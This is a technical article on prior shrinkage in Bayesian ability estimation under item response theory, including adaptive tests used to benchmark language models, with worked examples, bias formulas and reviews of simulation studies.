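# Prior shrinkage in ability estimates for examinees far above the calibration population

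## How an adaptive test turns answers into an ability estimate

Prior shrinkage moves an estimated test score toward the average of a reference population. It occurs in item response theory, a family of statistical methods for designing and scoring tests such as the Graduate Record Examination and the Graduate Management Admission Test. Researchers now apply these methods to AI models as well. Many of the scoring procedures are Bayesian, meaning that they combine an examinee's answers with a prior, a distribution of ability that the scorer assumes before the examinee answers anything. The prior usually describes the people or AI models on whom the developers first tried out the questions. For an examinee who resembles that group, the effect on the score is small and mostly helpful. An examinee far stronger than anyone in the group gets a score that is too low, and it can be much too low if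 the test is short.

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, so it needs a usable ability estimate after every answer. It therefore depends on the prior more than a fixed test does.

### The response model

Item response theory treats ability as a number, written θ (theta), which nobody observes directly. A response model gives the probability that an examinee of ability θ answers a particular question, or item, correctly. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, score language models with a widely used version, the two-parameter logistic:

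P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around b.

Suppose an easy item has b = −1 and a hard one has b = 2, both with a = 1. An examinee at θ = 0 has a 73% chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 12% chance on the hard one. At θ = 4, the chances are 99.3% and 88%. At θ = 5, the chance on the easy item rises only to 99.8%, so a correct answer to it barely helps distinguish between two very strong examinees.

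Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter, a floor on P that accounts for lucky guesses. With this floor, a correct answer to a hard item is weaker evidence of high ability, because a weak examinee might have guessed it. ATLAS, the adaptive test for language models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2025), includes this parameter.

All these formulas assume that, at a given θ, the answers to different items are independent, so their probabilities multiply. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when items paraphrase one another or draw on the same passage. It fails even for a language model with no memory of the previous question, because success on one such item still predicts success on the next.

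### Calibration and the scale

Before scoring a new examinee, the developers need values of a and b for every item. They get these by calibration, which means collecting answers from many examinees, the calibration population, and fitting the response model to them. The items and their fitted parameters make up the item bank. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 language models from a public leaderboard. Li and colleagues had more than 3,000 and used 90% of them, after removing the very weakest to bring the distribution of ability closer to a normal curve. Calibration takes many answers, but a new test taker then needs to answer only a small fraction of the items. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the example of estimating ability from 50 questions out of 37,682.

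Calibration does not determine the scale's zero or unit, because the response model contains θ and b only through their difference, multiplied by a. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, therefore impose two constraints, one to fix the zero and one to fix the unit.

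Developers can place these constraints on the items or on the examinees. *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* describes both options and says that, in the basic case, the simplest choice is to set the population's mean to zero and its variance to one. Marginal maximum likelihood, a common calibration method, has that choice built in. *Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* explains that the method averages over a standard normal distribution of abilities while it fits the items, rather than estimating each calibration examinee's ability.

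An ability of θ = 4 is usually four standard deviations above the mean of the calibration population. If abilities in that population follow a normal curve, about three examinees in 100,000 are above that level, so a calibration sample of about a hundred would almost never include one.

An ability estimate is also relative to the sample used to build the scale. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, explain that separately calibrated groups each receive their own arbitrary scale. A strong class and a weak class can both have average estimates near zero. To compare them, the tester has to link the scales, for instance by rescaling until examinees who belong to both groups have the same mean and standard deviation on each scale. An AI model at θ = 4 on a scale built from weak predecessors might be at θ = 1 on a scale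 built from its contemporaries, with no change in what it can do.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

A new examinee answers three items from the bank, all with a = 1 and with difficulties −1, 2 and 3. The examinee gets the first two right and the third wrong.

The likelihood is the probability of this exact pattern of answers at each possible θ. Here it is the probability of a correct answer to the first item, times the probability of a correct answer to the second, times the probability of a wrong answer to the third. The prior in this example is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior at every θ, then rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution of ability given the answers.

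| θ | Likelihood | Prior (relative to its peak) | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 1.000 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.607 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

These columns give three estimates. The maximum likelihood (ML) estimate, 2.56, is the θ at which the likelihood peaks. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, 0.81, is the θ at which the posterior peaks. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (Engicht, Bee and Koch, 2026) lists it under its other name, Bayes modal. The expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, 0.79, is the mean of the posterior.

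All three estimates use the same answers, but the two Bayesian ones are about 1.75 standard deviations below the ML estimate. This gap, called shrinkage, is wide because three answers provide very little evidence. The posterior standard deviation is 0.85, not much smaller than the prior's 1. More items would narrow the gap, at a rate that depends on how much evidence each one adds.

The prior matters just as much. *Conditioning Variables for Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that a prior full of high-ability students moves the posterior upward even when the responses are the same. Centring the example's prior at 2 instead of 0 raises the MAP estimate from 0.81 to 2.19.

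### Information and the adaptive loop

How much an item adds depends on who is answering it. The measure is Fisher information, which for the two-parameter response model is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

An item's information is greatest when θ equals b, where it is a²/4, so an item with a = 1 supplies at most 0.25. For an examinee at θ = 4, the hard item from before (b = 2) supplies 0.105 and the easy one (b = −1) less than 0.007. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 requires 45 perfectly matched items with a = 1. The examinee at θ = 4 would need 106 items if the bank had nothing harder than b = 2.

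Hofmann and colleagues illustrated the same dependence on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense questions. They simulated a language model whose ability rises from −7 to +7 during training. The most informative questions changed almost completely, from very easy ones at the start to very hard ones at the end.

An adaptive test exploits this. ATLAS is a typical case:

1. The estimate starts at θ = 0, the conventional middle of the scale, and the first item is the one whose difficulty lies nearest to it.
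2. After each answer the program recomputes the EAP estimate and its standard error.
3. It then works out the information of every unused item at the new estimate and draws the next item at random from the best five, so that it does not lean too heavily on one type of question.
4. Testing ends when the standard error falls below a set threshold, though never before 30 items or after 500.

Other adaptive tests use different rules for choosing items, scoring answers and stopping. Hofmann and colleagues always choose the most informative item, score by MAP and stop after a fixed number of items. *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment* (Bock and Mislevy, 1982) proposed stopping once the standard deviation of the posterior is small enough. In 500 simulated sessions with a target of 0.3 and items that allowed for guessing, about half finished within 24 items and 95%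 within 30, while the longest took 38.

These tests are appealing because they are short, but a very strong examinee spends the first part of one on items too easy to reveal much, while the ability estimate climbs from zero. Bock and Mislevy noted that for extreme abilities, successive estimates tend to approach the true value from the side nearer zero and may stop short of it when the test reaches its error criterion. The stopping rule doesn't prevent this, because ATLAS computes its standard error at the current estimate. If that estimate is too low, items that suit it look more informative than they are for the examinee.

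### Why test makers use a prior

Part of the reason for using a prior is practical. As long as every answer has been correct, the likelihood keeps rising with θ and ML has no finite value, whereas MAP and EAP exist from the first item on. An adaptive test needs an estimate to choose its second item, so this matters in every session. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes an adaptive medical test, gives finite and stable estimates as its reason for using EAP. Li and colleagues argue similarly. They score the complete bank with Warm's weighted likelihood estimate (WLE), which corrects the leading bias of ML without a population prior, but they consider it too unstable for the early stages of an adaptive test.

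The statistical reason for shrinking the estimate is that, as Bock and Mislevy note, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than EAP over the population that the prior describes. In the three-item example, an ML estimate of 2.56 could come from a truly exceptional examinee, or from a fairly good one who was lucky on the item with b = 2. Fairly good examinees are far more common in a standard normal population, so a scorer who discounts such results will be right more often than one who takes them at face value.

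That guarantee, however, applies to the average over all test takers. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* defines bias this way, as the mean difference between estimated and true ability. If a test scores examinees at θ = 2 half a unit too low and an equal number at θ = −2 half a unit too high, its average bias is zero.

Conditional bias is the average error for examinees who all have the same true ability, so overestimates at one ability level can't cancel underestimates at another. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* computes it at each of 13 points on the scale. By this measure, EAP is biased in any finite test except at the population mean. Its estimates are too high for weak examinees and too low for strong ones, which *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* calls the "well-known shrinkage effect".

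The two measures are compatible. At any fixed ability, mean squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its conditional bias. A prior reduces the variance but adds bias. Near the middle of the scale the bias is small, so the error falls. Far from the middle, the added squared bias can exceed the reduction in variance. The population average weights each ability by how many examinees have it, and almost none are at θ = 4, so a scoring method can be optimal on average and still have large errors there.

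This works tolerably well for most tests, since most examinees do come from something like the calibration population. Chapman (2022), in *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®*, a guide to scoring a large family of health questionnaires, writes, "It is a reasonable assumption that any individual is a member of the population." *On Reverse Shrinkage Effects and Shrinkage Overshoot* states, however, that EAP is optimal only if the prior matches the true distribution of ability, and that proper use requires the population taking the test to differ little from the one used to calibrate it. An AI model built to surpass every system in the calibration sample fails that condition, as does a prodigy who takes a test normed on ordinary pupils.

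## What the mathematics says about the size of the pull

In the three-answer example, the Bayesian estimates were about 1.75 below the ML estimate. A simple approximation gives this gap for any test from the examinee's distance from the prior mean, the information in the answers and the width of the prior.

### A weighted average of answers and prior

Near its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is roughly a downward parabola, and more information makes the parabola steeper. Let M be the ML estimate, where the peak lies, and I the information. The log-likelihood is then about −I(θ − M)²/2, plus a constant. A normal prior with mean μ and variance τ² contributes a second parabola, −(θ − μ)²/(2τ²). The two add up to a third parabola, so the posterior is approximately normal, and MAP and EAP agree. At its peak the slopes of the two parts cancel:

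I(M − θ) = (θ − μ)/τ²

Solving for θ gives the Bayesian estimate:

estimate = wM + (1 − w)μ, with w = Iτ²/(1 + Iτ²)

The estimate is an average of the ML estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision. Mislevy (1993), in *Some Formulas for Use with Bayesian Ability Estimates*, traces this formula to the statistician Truman Kelley, who published it in 1923. The formula is exact if an observed score equals true ability plus normal error with constant variance. In that case w, the weight on the ML estimate, is the test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between examinees. In item response theory the formula is an approximation, and Mislevy warns that in unfavourable cases even 80 items can be too few to make it accurate.

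If the ML estimates of an examinee average out to the true θ, the Bayesian ones average out to wθ + (1 − w)μ. The conditional bias is therefore

bias ≈ −(θ − μ)/(1 + Iτ²)

The numerator is the examinee's distance from the prior mean, so for a given test and prior, the estimate is pulled toward the mean by a fixed fraction of that distance. With I = 7.5 and τ = 1, the fraction is 1/8.5, or 12%. The pull is then 0.12 for an examinee one standard deviation above the mean and 0.47 for one at θ = 4.

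The information and the prior variance appear in the denominator only as a product, so doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces the bias as much as quadrupling the number of equally informative items. If either the information or the prior variance is close to zero, the estimate stays near μ whatever the examinee answers.

In a small check on real data, Mislevy scored the answers of 325 students to a 19-item test. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, which matched the group, the estimates averaged 0. He then rescored the answers with deliberately wrong priors. Moving the prior mean to −1 or +1 shifted the average estimate by only about 0.08, because the test was informative and w was about 0.92. When he also cut the prior variance to 0.25, the averages moved to −0.14 and +0.20. A misplaced prior does little harm if it is wide compared with the error of the test, but considerably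 more if it is narrow.

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, had derived the bias of the MAP estimate another way in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory* (1984). For a standard normal prior, his result is the bias of ML minus θ/I. The denominator is I rather than I + 1 because his expansion keeps only the leading terms for a long test. At θ = 4 and I = 7.5, his prior term is 0.53, compared with 0.47 from the weighted average. The ML term has the opposite sign because ML errs slightly away from the middle of the scale. When Lord plotted both biases for an SAT Verbal test, the MAP estimate had a larger bias than ML.

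The same algebra applies to differences. If two examinees take equally informative tests under the same prior, the term (1 − w)μ cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference between their ML estimates multiplied by w, so on average a true difference D appears as

D × Iτ²/(1 + Iτ²)

A gain of one unit between an older and a newer examinee thus appears as 0.88 of a unit when I = 7.5 and τ = 1. Averaging ten separately scored 30-item tests reduces random error but not this bias. Scoring all 300 answers together multiplies I by ten and cuts the bias at θ = 4 from about 0.47 to about 0.05.

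### Thirty items, worked through

This example uses a 30-item test, with a = 1 and b = 2 for every item, scored by MAP with a standard normal prior. Each examinee's score is set to its expected value under the response model, which need not be a whole number, to remove random variation from the calculation. An examinee at θ = 4 has an 88% chance of answering each item correctly and so scores 26.42 out of 30.

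The MAP estimate m is the point where the pull of the answers balances that of the prior. For these items the condition is

30[P(θ) − P(m)] = m

The left side is the examinee's number of correct answers minus the number expected at m. The right side is the slope of the log-prior at m, with its sign reversed. At m = 3.23 the response model predicts 23.20 correct answers, 3.23 fewer than the examinee gave, so both sides equal 3.23. The table shows this case, a weaker examinee on the same items, and the examinee at 4 on items of matching difficulty.

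| Item difficulty b | True ability | Information at true ability | Estimate by the linear formula | MAP estimate | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.90 | 2.57 | 2.60 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.15 | 3.04 | 3.23 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.50 | 3.53 | 3.52 | −0.48 |

For the examinee at 4 on the easy items, the linear formula predicts a bias of −0.96, but the actual bias is −0.77. The formula uses the information at the true ability, which is only 3.15 because items with b = 2 are much too easy there. As the prior pulls the estimate down toward the items' difficulty, their information rises, reaching 5.26 at 3.23, so the responses increasingly counteract the prior. The average information between 3.23 and 4 is 4.17, and with that value the formula gives the correct −0.77. With the matched items, the prior pulls the estimate away from b = 4, so the information falls a little and the formula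 slightly understates the bias.

Fixing the score at its expected value makes little difference to these results. For the examinee at 4 on the easy items, averaging the estimate over the distribution of possible scores gives 3.24 instead of 3.23.

On the easy items, a true gain of 1.00 from ability 3 to ability 4 is estimated as 0.63. This is less than the factor w would suggest, whether w is calculated with the information at θ = 3 (0.86) or at θ = 4 (0.76). Multiplying the true gain by w gives the estimated gain only if both examinees take equally informative tests. Here the stronger examinee's answers carry less information, so the prior pulls that estimate toward its mean by a larger fraction of a longer distance. If each examinee instead answered 30 items at their own level, the estimates would be 2.64 and 3.52, and the estimated gain would be 0.88, which matches the formula.

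One correction is to undo the shrinkage by dividing the estimate's distance from the population mean by the reliability. Bock and Mislevy note that this would remove most of the bias but increase the mean squared error over the whole population. In the normal approximation, it recovers the ML estimate. It works well for the matched items, raising the estimate from 3.52 to 4.02. For the easy items, a tester who computes the information at the estimate gets only 3.84. The general reason, according to Lord, is that the bias isn't a linear function of θ, so no linear rescaling can remove it everywhere.

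### The prior, the bank and the item parameters

A very strong examinee's score can be too low because of the prior, but the bank may also have too few hard items, or the item parameters may be wrong at high ability. These problems often occur together, but their effects on the score change in different ways when the tester changes the scoring method or lengthens the test.

Scoring by ML removes the prior's contribution. If the examinee at 4 gets the expected score, the ML estimate is exactly 4 on both the easy and the matched items. The prior's contribution also shrinks as the test gets longer. Increasing the number of items at b = 2 from 30 to 90 raises the MAP estimate from 3.23 to 3.66.

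A shortage of hard items affects the pull mainly by lowering I. Under ML, it makes the score less precise but doesn't pull it toward the mean. The standard error at θ = 4 is 0.56 on the easy items and 0.37 on the matched ones. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes the same loss of precision in conventional fixed tests, which often use items of average difficulty. These tests are precise for examinees near the average and much less precise for others.

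With Bayesian scoring, the shortage also puts a ceiling on the estimate. An examinee who answers all 30 items at b = 2 correctly gets a MAP estimate of 3.90, the highest possible on that test. For a newer examinee with a true ability of 6, the estimate at the expected score is 3.78, so the estimates for abilities 4 and 6 differ by only 0.56. Responses to these items give little information about how far above them such an examinee is, so the prior pulls the estimate toward the calibration population.

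Errors in the item parameters are harder to notice, since they bias every estimator. Suppose that 5% of correct solutions are marked wrong for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a misread format or a faulty answer key, while the response model assumes that P rises to 100%. The examinee at 4 then gets 84% of the items with b = 2 right instead of 88%. The ML estimate is 3.63, and adding the prior lowers it to 3.02. Ten times as many items would not change the ML estimate. At a true ability of 6, the same 5% error rate lowers the ML estimate to 4.63. The loss grows with ability because, under the response model, each wrong answer on an easy item is strong evidence against a very high θ.

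Item difficulties can be wrong too. Calibration programs sometimes place priors on item parameters as well as on abilities, and Lord considered regression toward the mean more serious for difficulty than for discrimination or the guessing floor. If the calibration sets every b half a unit too low, the ML estimate of ability will also be half a unit too low, because the response model depends on ability and difficulty only through θ − b. Hard items are the most prone to calibration error because few calibration examinees answered them correctly. Parameter errors can also inflate a score, as can memorising some of the items, which the response model doesn't account for.

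A tester can partly separate these causes by rescoring the same answers with ML or a much wider prior, and by adding harder items. If rescoring raises the estimate, the prior caused that much of the shortfall. If the estimate stays low with no prior and plenty of well-matched items, the parameters may be wrong, or the examinee may not be as strong as assumed.

### Feedback through item choice and stopping

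The prior affects only the final ability estimate in a fixed test, but in an adaptive test it also affects which questions the examinee sees, because the program chooses each item to suit an estimate that the prior has already pulled down.

Suppose the bank has an item at every difficulty, all with a = 1, and the program always picks one with b equal to the current MAP estimate. The estimate starts at 0, and the examinee answers every item correctly. The estimate is 0.40 after one answer, 1.54 after five and 2.54 after ten. An examinee at θ = 4 has a 43% chance of answering all ten correctly. The items are far too easy for this examinee and supply a total information of 0.70 at θ = 4, whereas ten well-matched items would supply 2.5.

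Like ATLAS, the program calculates information at its own ability estimate, here 2.54, where the same ten items have a total information of 1.74. It would report a posterior standard error of 0.60, but the information at the examinee's true ability implies a maximum-likelihood standard error of about 1.2.

The feedback slows the estimate's rise but does not stop it, because items that are too easy produce more correct answers, which keep moving the estimate upward. The loss of information also becomes small once the estimate is fairly close to the examinee's true ability. An item whose difficulty is 0.8 below that ability still supplies 86% of the maximum information, so late in a long test most of the remaining bias comes directly from the prior.

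*A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* describes how a careless slip, a guess or a misreading can distort the ability estimate and lead to a series of unsuitable items. Such answers can push the estimate either way, but when a strong examinee slips on an early easy item, the mistake lowers the estimate, adding to the prior's downward pull.

The prior also shortens the test when the stopping rule is based on posterior spread, because the prior's precision counts toward the target as if it were evidence from the examinee. In the normal approximation, the posterior precision is I + 1/τ². A standard deviation of 0.3 requires a total precision of 11.1. A standard normal prior supplies 1 of this before the first question, so the items need to supply only 10.1, and the test can end after 41 perfectly matched items instead of 45.

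If the test stops when the posterior standard deviation reaches s, the prior's weight at that moment is s²/τ², and the bias formula becomes

bias at stopping ≈ −(θ − μ)s²/τ²

With s = 0.3 and τ = 1, the estimate falls short of true ability by 9% of the distance from the prior mean, or 0.36 at θ = 4. With s = 0.4, the shortfall at θ = 4 is 0.64. Bock and Mislevy's simulations are consistent with this. When the stopping rule was strict enough and ability was within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, the average estimate rose almost linearly with true ability, with a slope equal to the reliability.

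A narrower prior shortens the test and increases the bias. With τ = 0.5, the prior supplies 4 of the 11.1 units of precision, and the test can stop after 29 matched items. The prior's weight is 36%, which pulls the estimate for an examinee at θ = 4 down by 1.44. By the program's criterion, this test is as precise as the 41-item test.

### What the optimality of EAP requires

EAP's advantage in mean squared error depends on the examinee being a random draw from the prior. Under that condition, the estimates are also unbiased in the sense that examinees who receive an EAP estimate of 3.5 have an average true ability of 3.5. This is not the same as having no conditional bias. The group includes examinees at 4 whose estimates the prior pulled down, as well as examinees at 3 who were lucky.

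This balance fails when the examinee comes from a different population. Suppose the examinees now taking the test have abilities with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, on a scale whose calibration population had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One of them gets an ML estimate of 4 from a test with I = 7.5. A prior matching this group gives an estimate of 3.83, and the calibration population's prior gives 3.53. The second estimate is 0.30 below the best available guess and 0.47 below the ML estimate. Some of that 0.47 reduction is justified, because a result that is unusually high even for this group probably includes some luck.

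The normal approximation also shows where shrinkage stops paying for an examinee of known ability. The mean squared error of ML is 1/I at every θ. The Bayesian estimate has the smaller variance w²/I, to which the squared bias adds (1 − w)²(θ − μ)². *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the same comparison for many parameters estimated together: the error of ML is constant, while that of the Bayes estimate grows with the squared distance from the prior mean. Setting the two errors equal gives a break-even distance of

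|θ − μ| = √(2τ² + 1/I)

With τ = 1 and I = 7.5, the prior improves accuracy for examinees within 1.46 of the prior mean and reduces it for those farther away. About one examinee in seven is farther away even when the population exactly matches the prior. At θ = 4, the mean squared error is 0.33 for the Bayesian estimate and 0.13 for ML. Averaged over the whole population, it is 0.118 for the Bayesian estimate and 0.133 for ML, so the total gain among examinees near the middle is slightly larger than the total loss among those at the edges.

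Lord doubted that this average was the right thing to minimise. He argued that large differences at the extremes of the scale matter much less for most practical purposes than small ones in the middle, yet a procedure that minimises squared error on θ gives most weight to the extremes. He added that testers who cared about the extremes would put more very easy or very hard items in their tests. His reasoning suits an examination with a pass mark near the average, but not a tester who mainly wants to know how far the best examinee has moved ahead of the rest. Such a tester would do well to include more very hard items, as Lord's remark implies. Lord also pointed out that the best estimator depends on the scale, since one that minimises squared error in θ doesn't generally minimise it in the expected percentage of correct answers.

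### Order and distance

Shrinkage can badly distort the distances between examinees while leaving their order intact. Under the two-parameter response model, the likelihood depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. For examinees who take the same items and share the same prior, both the ML and the MAP estimates rise with this sum, so the two methods rank these examinees in the same order. This argument does not directly apply to models with a guessing floor, where the weight of a correct answer depends on the examinee's ability.

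When examinees take different items, the information can differ too, and the estimates may then rank the examinees in the wrong order. An examinee at 4 who takes the 30 items with b = 2 gets an estimate of 3.23, while an examinee at 3.8 who takes 30 items with b = 3.8 gets 3.35. Even with no luck in either examinee's responses, the second estimate is higher because the items match that examinee's ability better, which reduces the pull of the prior.

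Different priors can reverse an order too. In the test of 30 items with b = 4, moving the prior mean from 0 to 1 raises the estimate for a score of 15 from 3.52 to 3.64. Mislevy discusses a case in which girls and boys differ in average ability. A separate prior for each group would give a girl and a boy different scores for identical answers. He writes that this may estimate each child's ability better, but that it is "not the way to run a fair contest". A common prior restores the order but biases the group averages, because it pulls each group's mean toward the overall mean by the same factor w.

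For personnel decisions, Bock and Mislevy therefore ask that competing candidates' estimates use the same prior and have the same precision. Lord similarly thought that shrunken estimates may pose no problem for a single test and a single group, because they hardly affect the rank order. He was more cautious about comparing individuals across groups, tests and dates, and thought testers needed more experience before relying on Bayesian scores for this. Comparisons between successive generations of examinees fall into this second category.

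### When a test measures several abilities

Everything so far assumes a single ability, for which a normal prior can only move the estimate toward the prior mean. With several abilities, an individual estimate can move away from its prior mean or past it. Jordan (2022), in *On Reverse Shrinkage Effects and Shrinkage Overshoot*, gives the example of John, who takes an intelligence test with a numerical and a verbal scale, both with a prior mean of 100. His ML scores are 112 and 104. The prior changes them to 108 and 106, moving his verbal score away from the mean. Another test taker, Bob, goes from 105 and 99 to 103 and 101. His verbal score crosses the mean, which Jordan calls shrinkage overshoot.

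These results are easier to understand in terms of the sum and difference of the two abilities. If many items draw on both abilities, the answers give a lot of information about the sum and much less about the difference. The prior has the most influence where the answers give the least information, so it shrinks the difference more. John's two scores are together 16 points above the mean before shrinkage and 14 after it, but the difference between them falls from 8 points to 2. Bringing the scores closer together lowers the higher one and raises the lower one, which is his verbal score. This rise is larger than the drop from the general movement toward 100, so his verbal score increases.

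Jordan proves when this can happen in linear factor models, where each subtest score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus error. Suppose that no ability lowers any score and the priors on the abilities are independent. If some subtests depend on more than one ability, there is always a pattern of scores that produces the effect. If each subtest measures only one ability, the effect is impossible, but it can occur if the prior instead treats the abilities as correlated. High numerical scores then count as indirect evidence of verbal ability and can raise a verbal estimate that was already above average.

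Making the prior flat for one ability doesn't help. Jordan considers two abilities that both raise performance on every item, with a normal prior on one and a flat prior on the other. For any examinee whose ML estimates are finite and above the prior mean on both, these priors must move one of the two estimates farther from the mean.

The effect is common but usually small. Jordan simulated examinees on a battery of 25 working-memory tasks with three independent abilities. In 38% of cases, at least one estimate moved away from its prior mean, typically by 0.035 standard deviations and rarely by as much as 0.17. Overshoot occurred in 6% of cases. In a second simulation, based on a health questionnaire with correlated scales, 47% of cases had at least one estimate that was farther from its prior mean under a stronger prior than under a weaker one.

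None of this contradicts the optimality result, which concerns average error. However, the order of two examinees on one ability can now change even when they take the same items under the same prior. This cannot happen with a single ability under the two-parameter response model.

Shrinkage is a particular problem for an examinee far above the calibration population whose abilities are uneven. Suppose the ML estimates are 4 on one ability and 1 on the other, and the test is informative enough that shrinkage preserves 95% of their sum but only 30% of their difference. The Bayesian estimates are then about 2.8 and 1.9. The prior lowers the estimate of the stronger ability by more than a unit and nearly doubles the estimate of the weaker one.

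## Simulation studies of bias at the extremes

In a simulation, a researcher chooses an examinee's true ability, generates random answers from the response model and scores them using the real test's scoring method. Repeating this many times at one ability gives the conditional bias directly, which is impossible with real examinees because their true abilities are unknown. The simulations agree well with the bias formula up to about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. They also reveal sources of error that the formula omits, such as an early careless mistake or a badly chosen starting point.

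### Adaptive EAP with an ideal item bank

Bock and Mislevy simulated 100 adaptive tests at each ability from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.2. The prior was standard normal, every test began with an estimate of 0, and answers followed a three-parameter response model with a guessing floor of 0.2. After each answer, the program assumed an item with the most informative difficulty for the current estimate, rather than choosing one from a real item bank. Separate sets of tests stopped when the posterior standard deviation reached 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2.

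All the items had a discrimination of 1, almost certainly under an older convention that multiplies the exponent of the response model by 1.7. Without that factor, each item would supply at most 0.17 units of information, and a test would need about 60 items to reach a posterior standard deviation of 0.3. With it, each item supplies up to 0.49 units and about 21 items are enough, which is close to the average of 25 that Bock and Mislevy report.

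The table shows the bias implied by the linear relation described earlier, whose slope is the reliability. The average estimates followed this relation closely under the two stricter stopping rules. The last column extends the relation beyond the abilities in the simulation.

| Posterior standard deviation at stopping | Reliability | Bias at θ = 2 | Bias at θ = 2.5 | Bias at θ = 4 (extrapolated) |
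|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

Bock and Mislevy describe the bias as negligible for 95% of the population once reliability reaches 0.9, "amounting to at most about .1 standard deviations". This figure understates the bias under the 0.3 rule, because the 95% includes examinees out to about θ = 2, where a line with a slope of 0.9 is 0.2 below the true ability. A bias of 0.1 fits the strictest rule better. For abilities farther out, they say only that the bias becomes appreciable.

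The simulations used an ideal item bank, so a real test with the same prior and stopping rule is unlikely to have less bias. However, the grid used to compute EAP probably added to the bias at the very top. EAP is computed as an average of grid points weighted by the posterior, and the grid in this article ran from −3 to 3, so an examinee at θ = 3 could never receive an estimate above 3. In the normal approximation, cutting off the posterior at 3 lowers this examinee's average estimate by up to 0.1, in addition to the 0.27 from the prior under the 0.3 rule.

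For real populations, Bock and Mislevy recommended a grid of about 80 points between −4 and 4. This is ample for examinees who resemble the calibration population, but it limits an examinee at θ = 5 to an estimate below 4. Adding items reduces ordinary shrinkage but can't raise the estimate past that limit. A tester who sees estimates clustered just below the top of the grid should extend the grid before changing anything else.

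Bock and Mislevy also found that, at each true ability, the standard deviation of the estimates was very close to the posterior standard deviation. They took this as support for treating the posterior standard deviation as an ordinary standard error. But it measures only how far the estimates scatter around their own average, which differs from the true ability. Under the 0.3 rule, the estimates for an examinee at θ = 4 average about 3.64 in the normal approximation. An interval of 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate then contains the true ability in 79% of tests instead of 95%. At θ = 6, the figure is only 57%.

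A single simulated test of 20 items, based on the Word Knowledge section of a military aptitude battery, illustrated the method. By the end of the test, the posterior standard deviation was about 0.25, and the likelihood and posterior were almost indistinguishable. But the examinee's true ability was −0.5, where the prior has very little effect. The bias formula gives an expected pull toward the prior mean of about 0.03 at that ability, compared with 0.25 at θ = 4 for the same posterior standard deviation.

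### Bias against squared error

Wang and Vispoel (1998), in *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared ML with EAP, MAP and an older Bayesian method by the statistician R. J. Owen. Owen's method approximates the posterior after each answer with a normal distribution and uses that as the prior for the next item. Because of this approximation, the estimate depends on the order of the items, unlike the EAP estimate.

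ML had the lowest bias in these simulations but larger standard errors and a larger root mean squared error than the Bayesian methods. Its estimates were also less closely related to true ability, and tests that used it were less efficient. Among the Bayesian methods, EAP gave the best overall results and Owen's method the worst.

ML performed worse partly because of its occasional wild estimates. Bock and Mislevy note that an unfavourable set of answers can produce an extreme outlier under ML, while EAP and MAP give only values that could plausibly have come from the prior. This protects ordinary examinees from absurd scores.

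An average squared error depends on which examinees are included. In the normal approximation with 7.5 units of information, the Bayesian estimate had a slightly smaller mean squared error than ML over a standard normal population, 0.118 against 0.133. With the same test and scoring but equal weight on each of Bock and Mislevy's 31 ability levels, the Bayesian error rises to 0.148 while that of ML stays at 0.133. Six of those 31 levels are at θ = 2 or higher, compared with about 2% of a normal population. A single average error therefore gives little information about strong examinees unless the researcher also states how many of them the simulation included.

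ML performs worse in real adaptive tests than this approximation predicts. Wang and Vispoel found that the standard errors calculated from the test information understated ML's actual errors, while the posterior standard deviations of the Bayesian methods were accurate. Suppose ML's true standard error is 20% larger than the information implies. The distance at which ML becomes more accurate than the Bayesian estimate then grows from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. At θ = 4, ML still has the smaller squared error, 0.19 against 0.33. The Bayesian estimators' advantage in simulations therefore holds over a wide middle range, but not for examinees far outside the population.

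Correcting a Bayesian estimator for bias tends to reduce its advantage in overall error. In *Reducing Bias in CAT Trait Estimation*, Wang and Hanson tested a corrected version of MAP that significantly reduced bias in fixed-length tests but slightly raised the root mean squared error.

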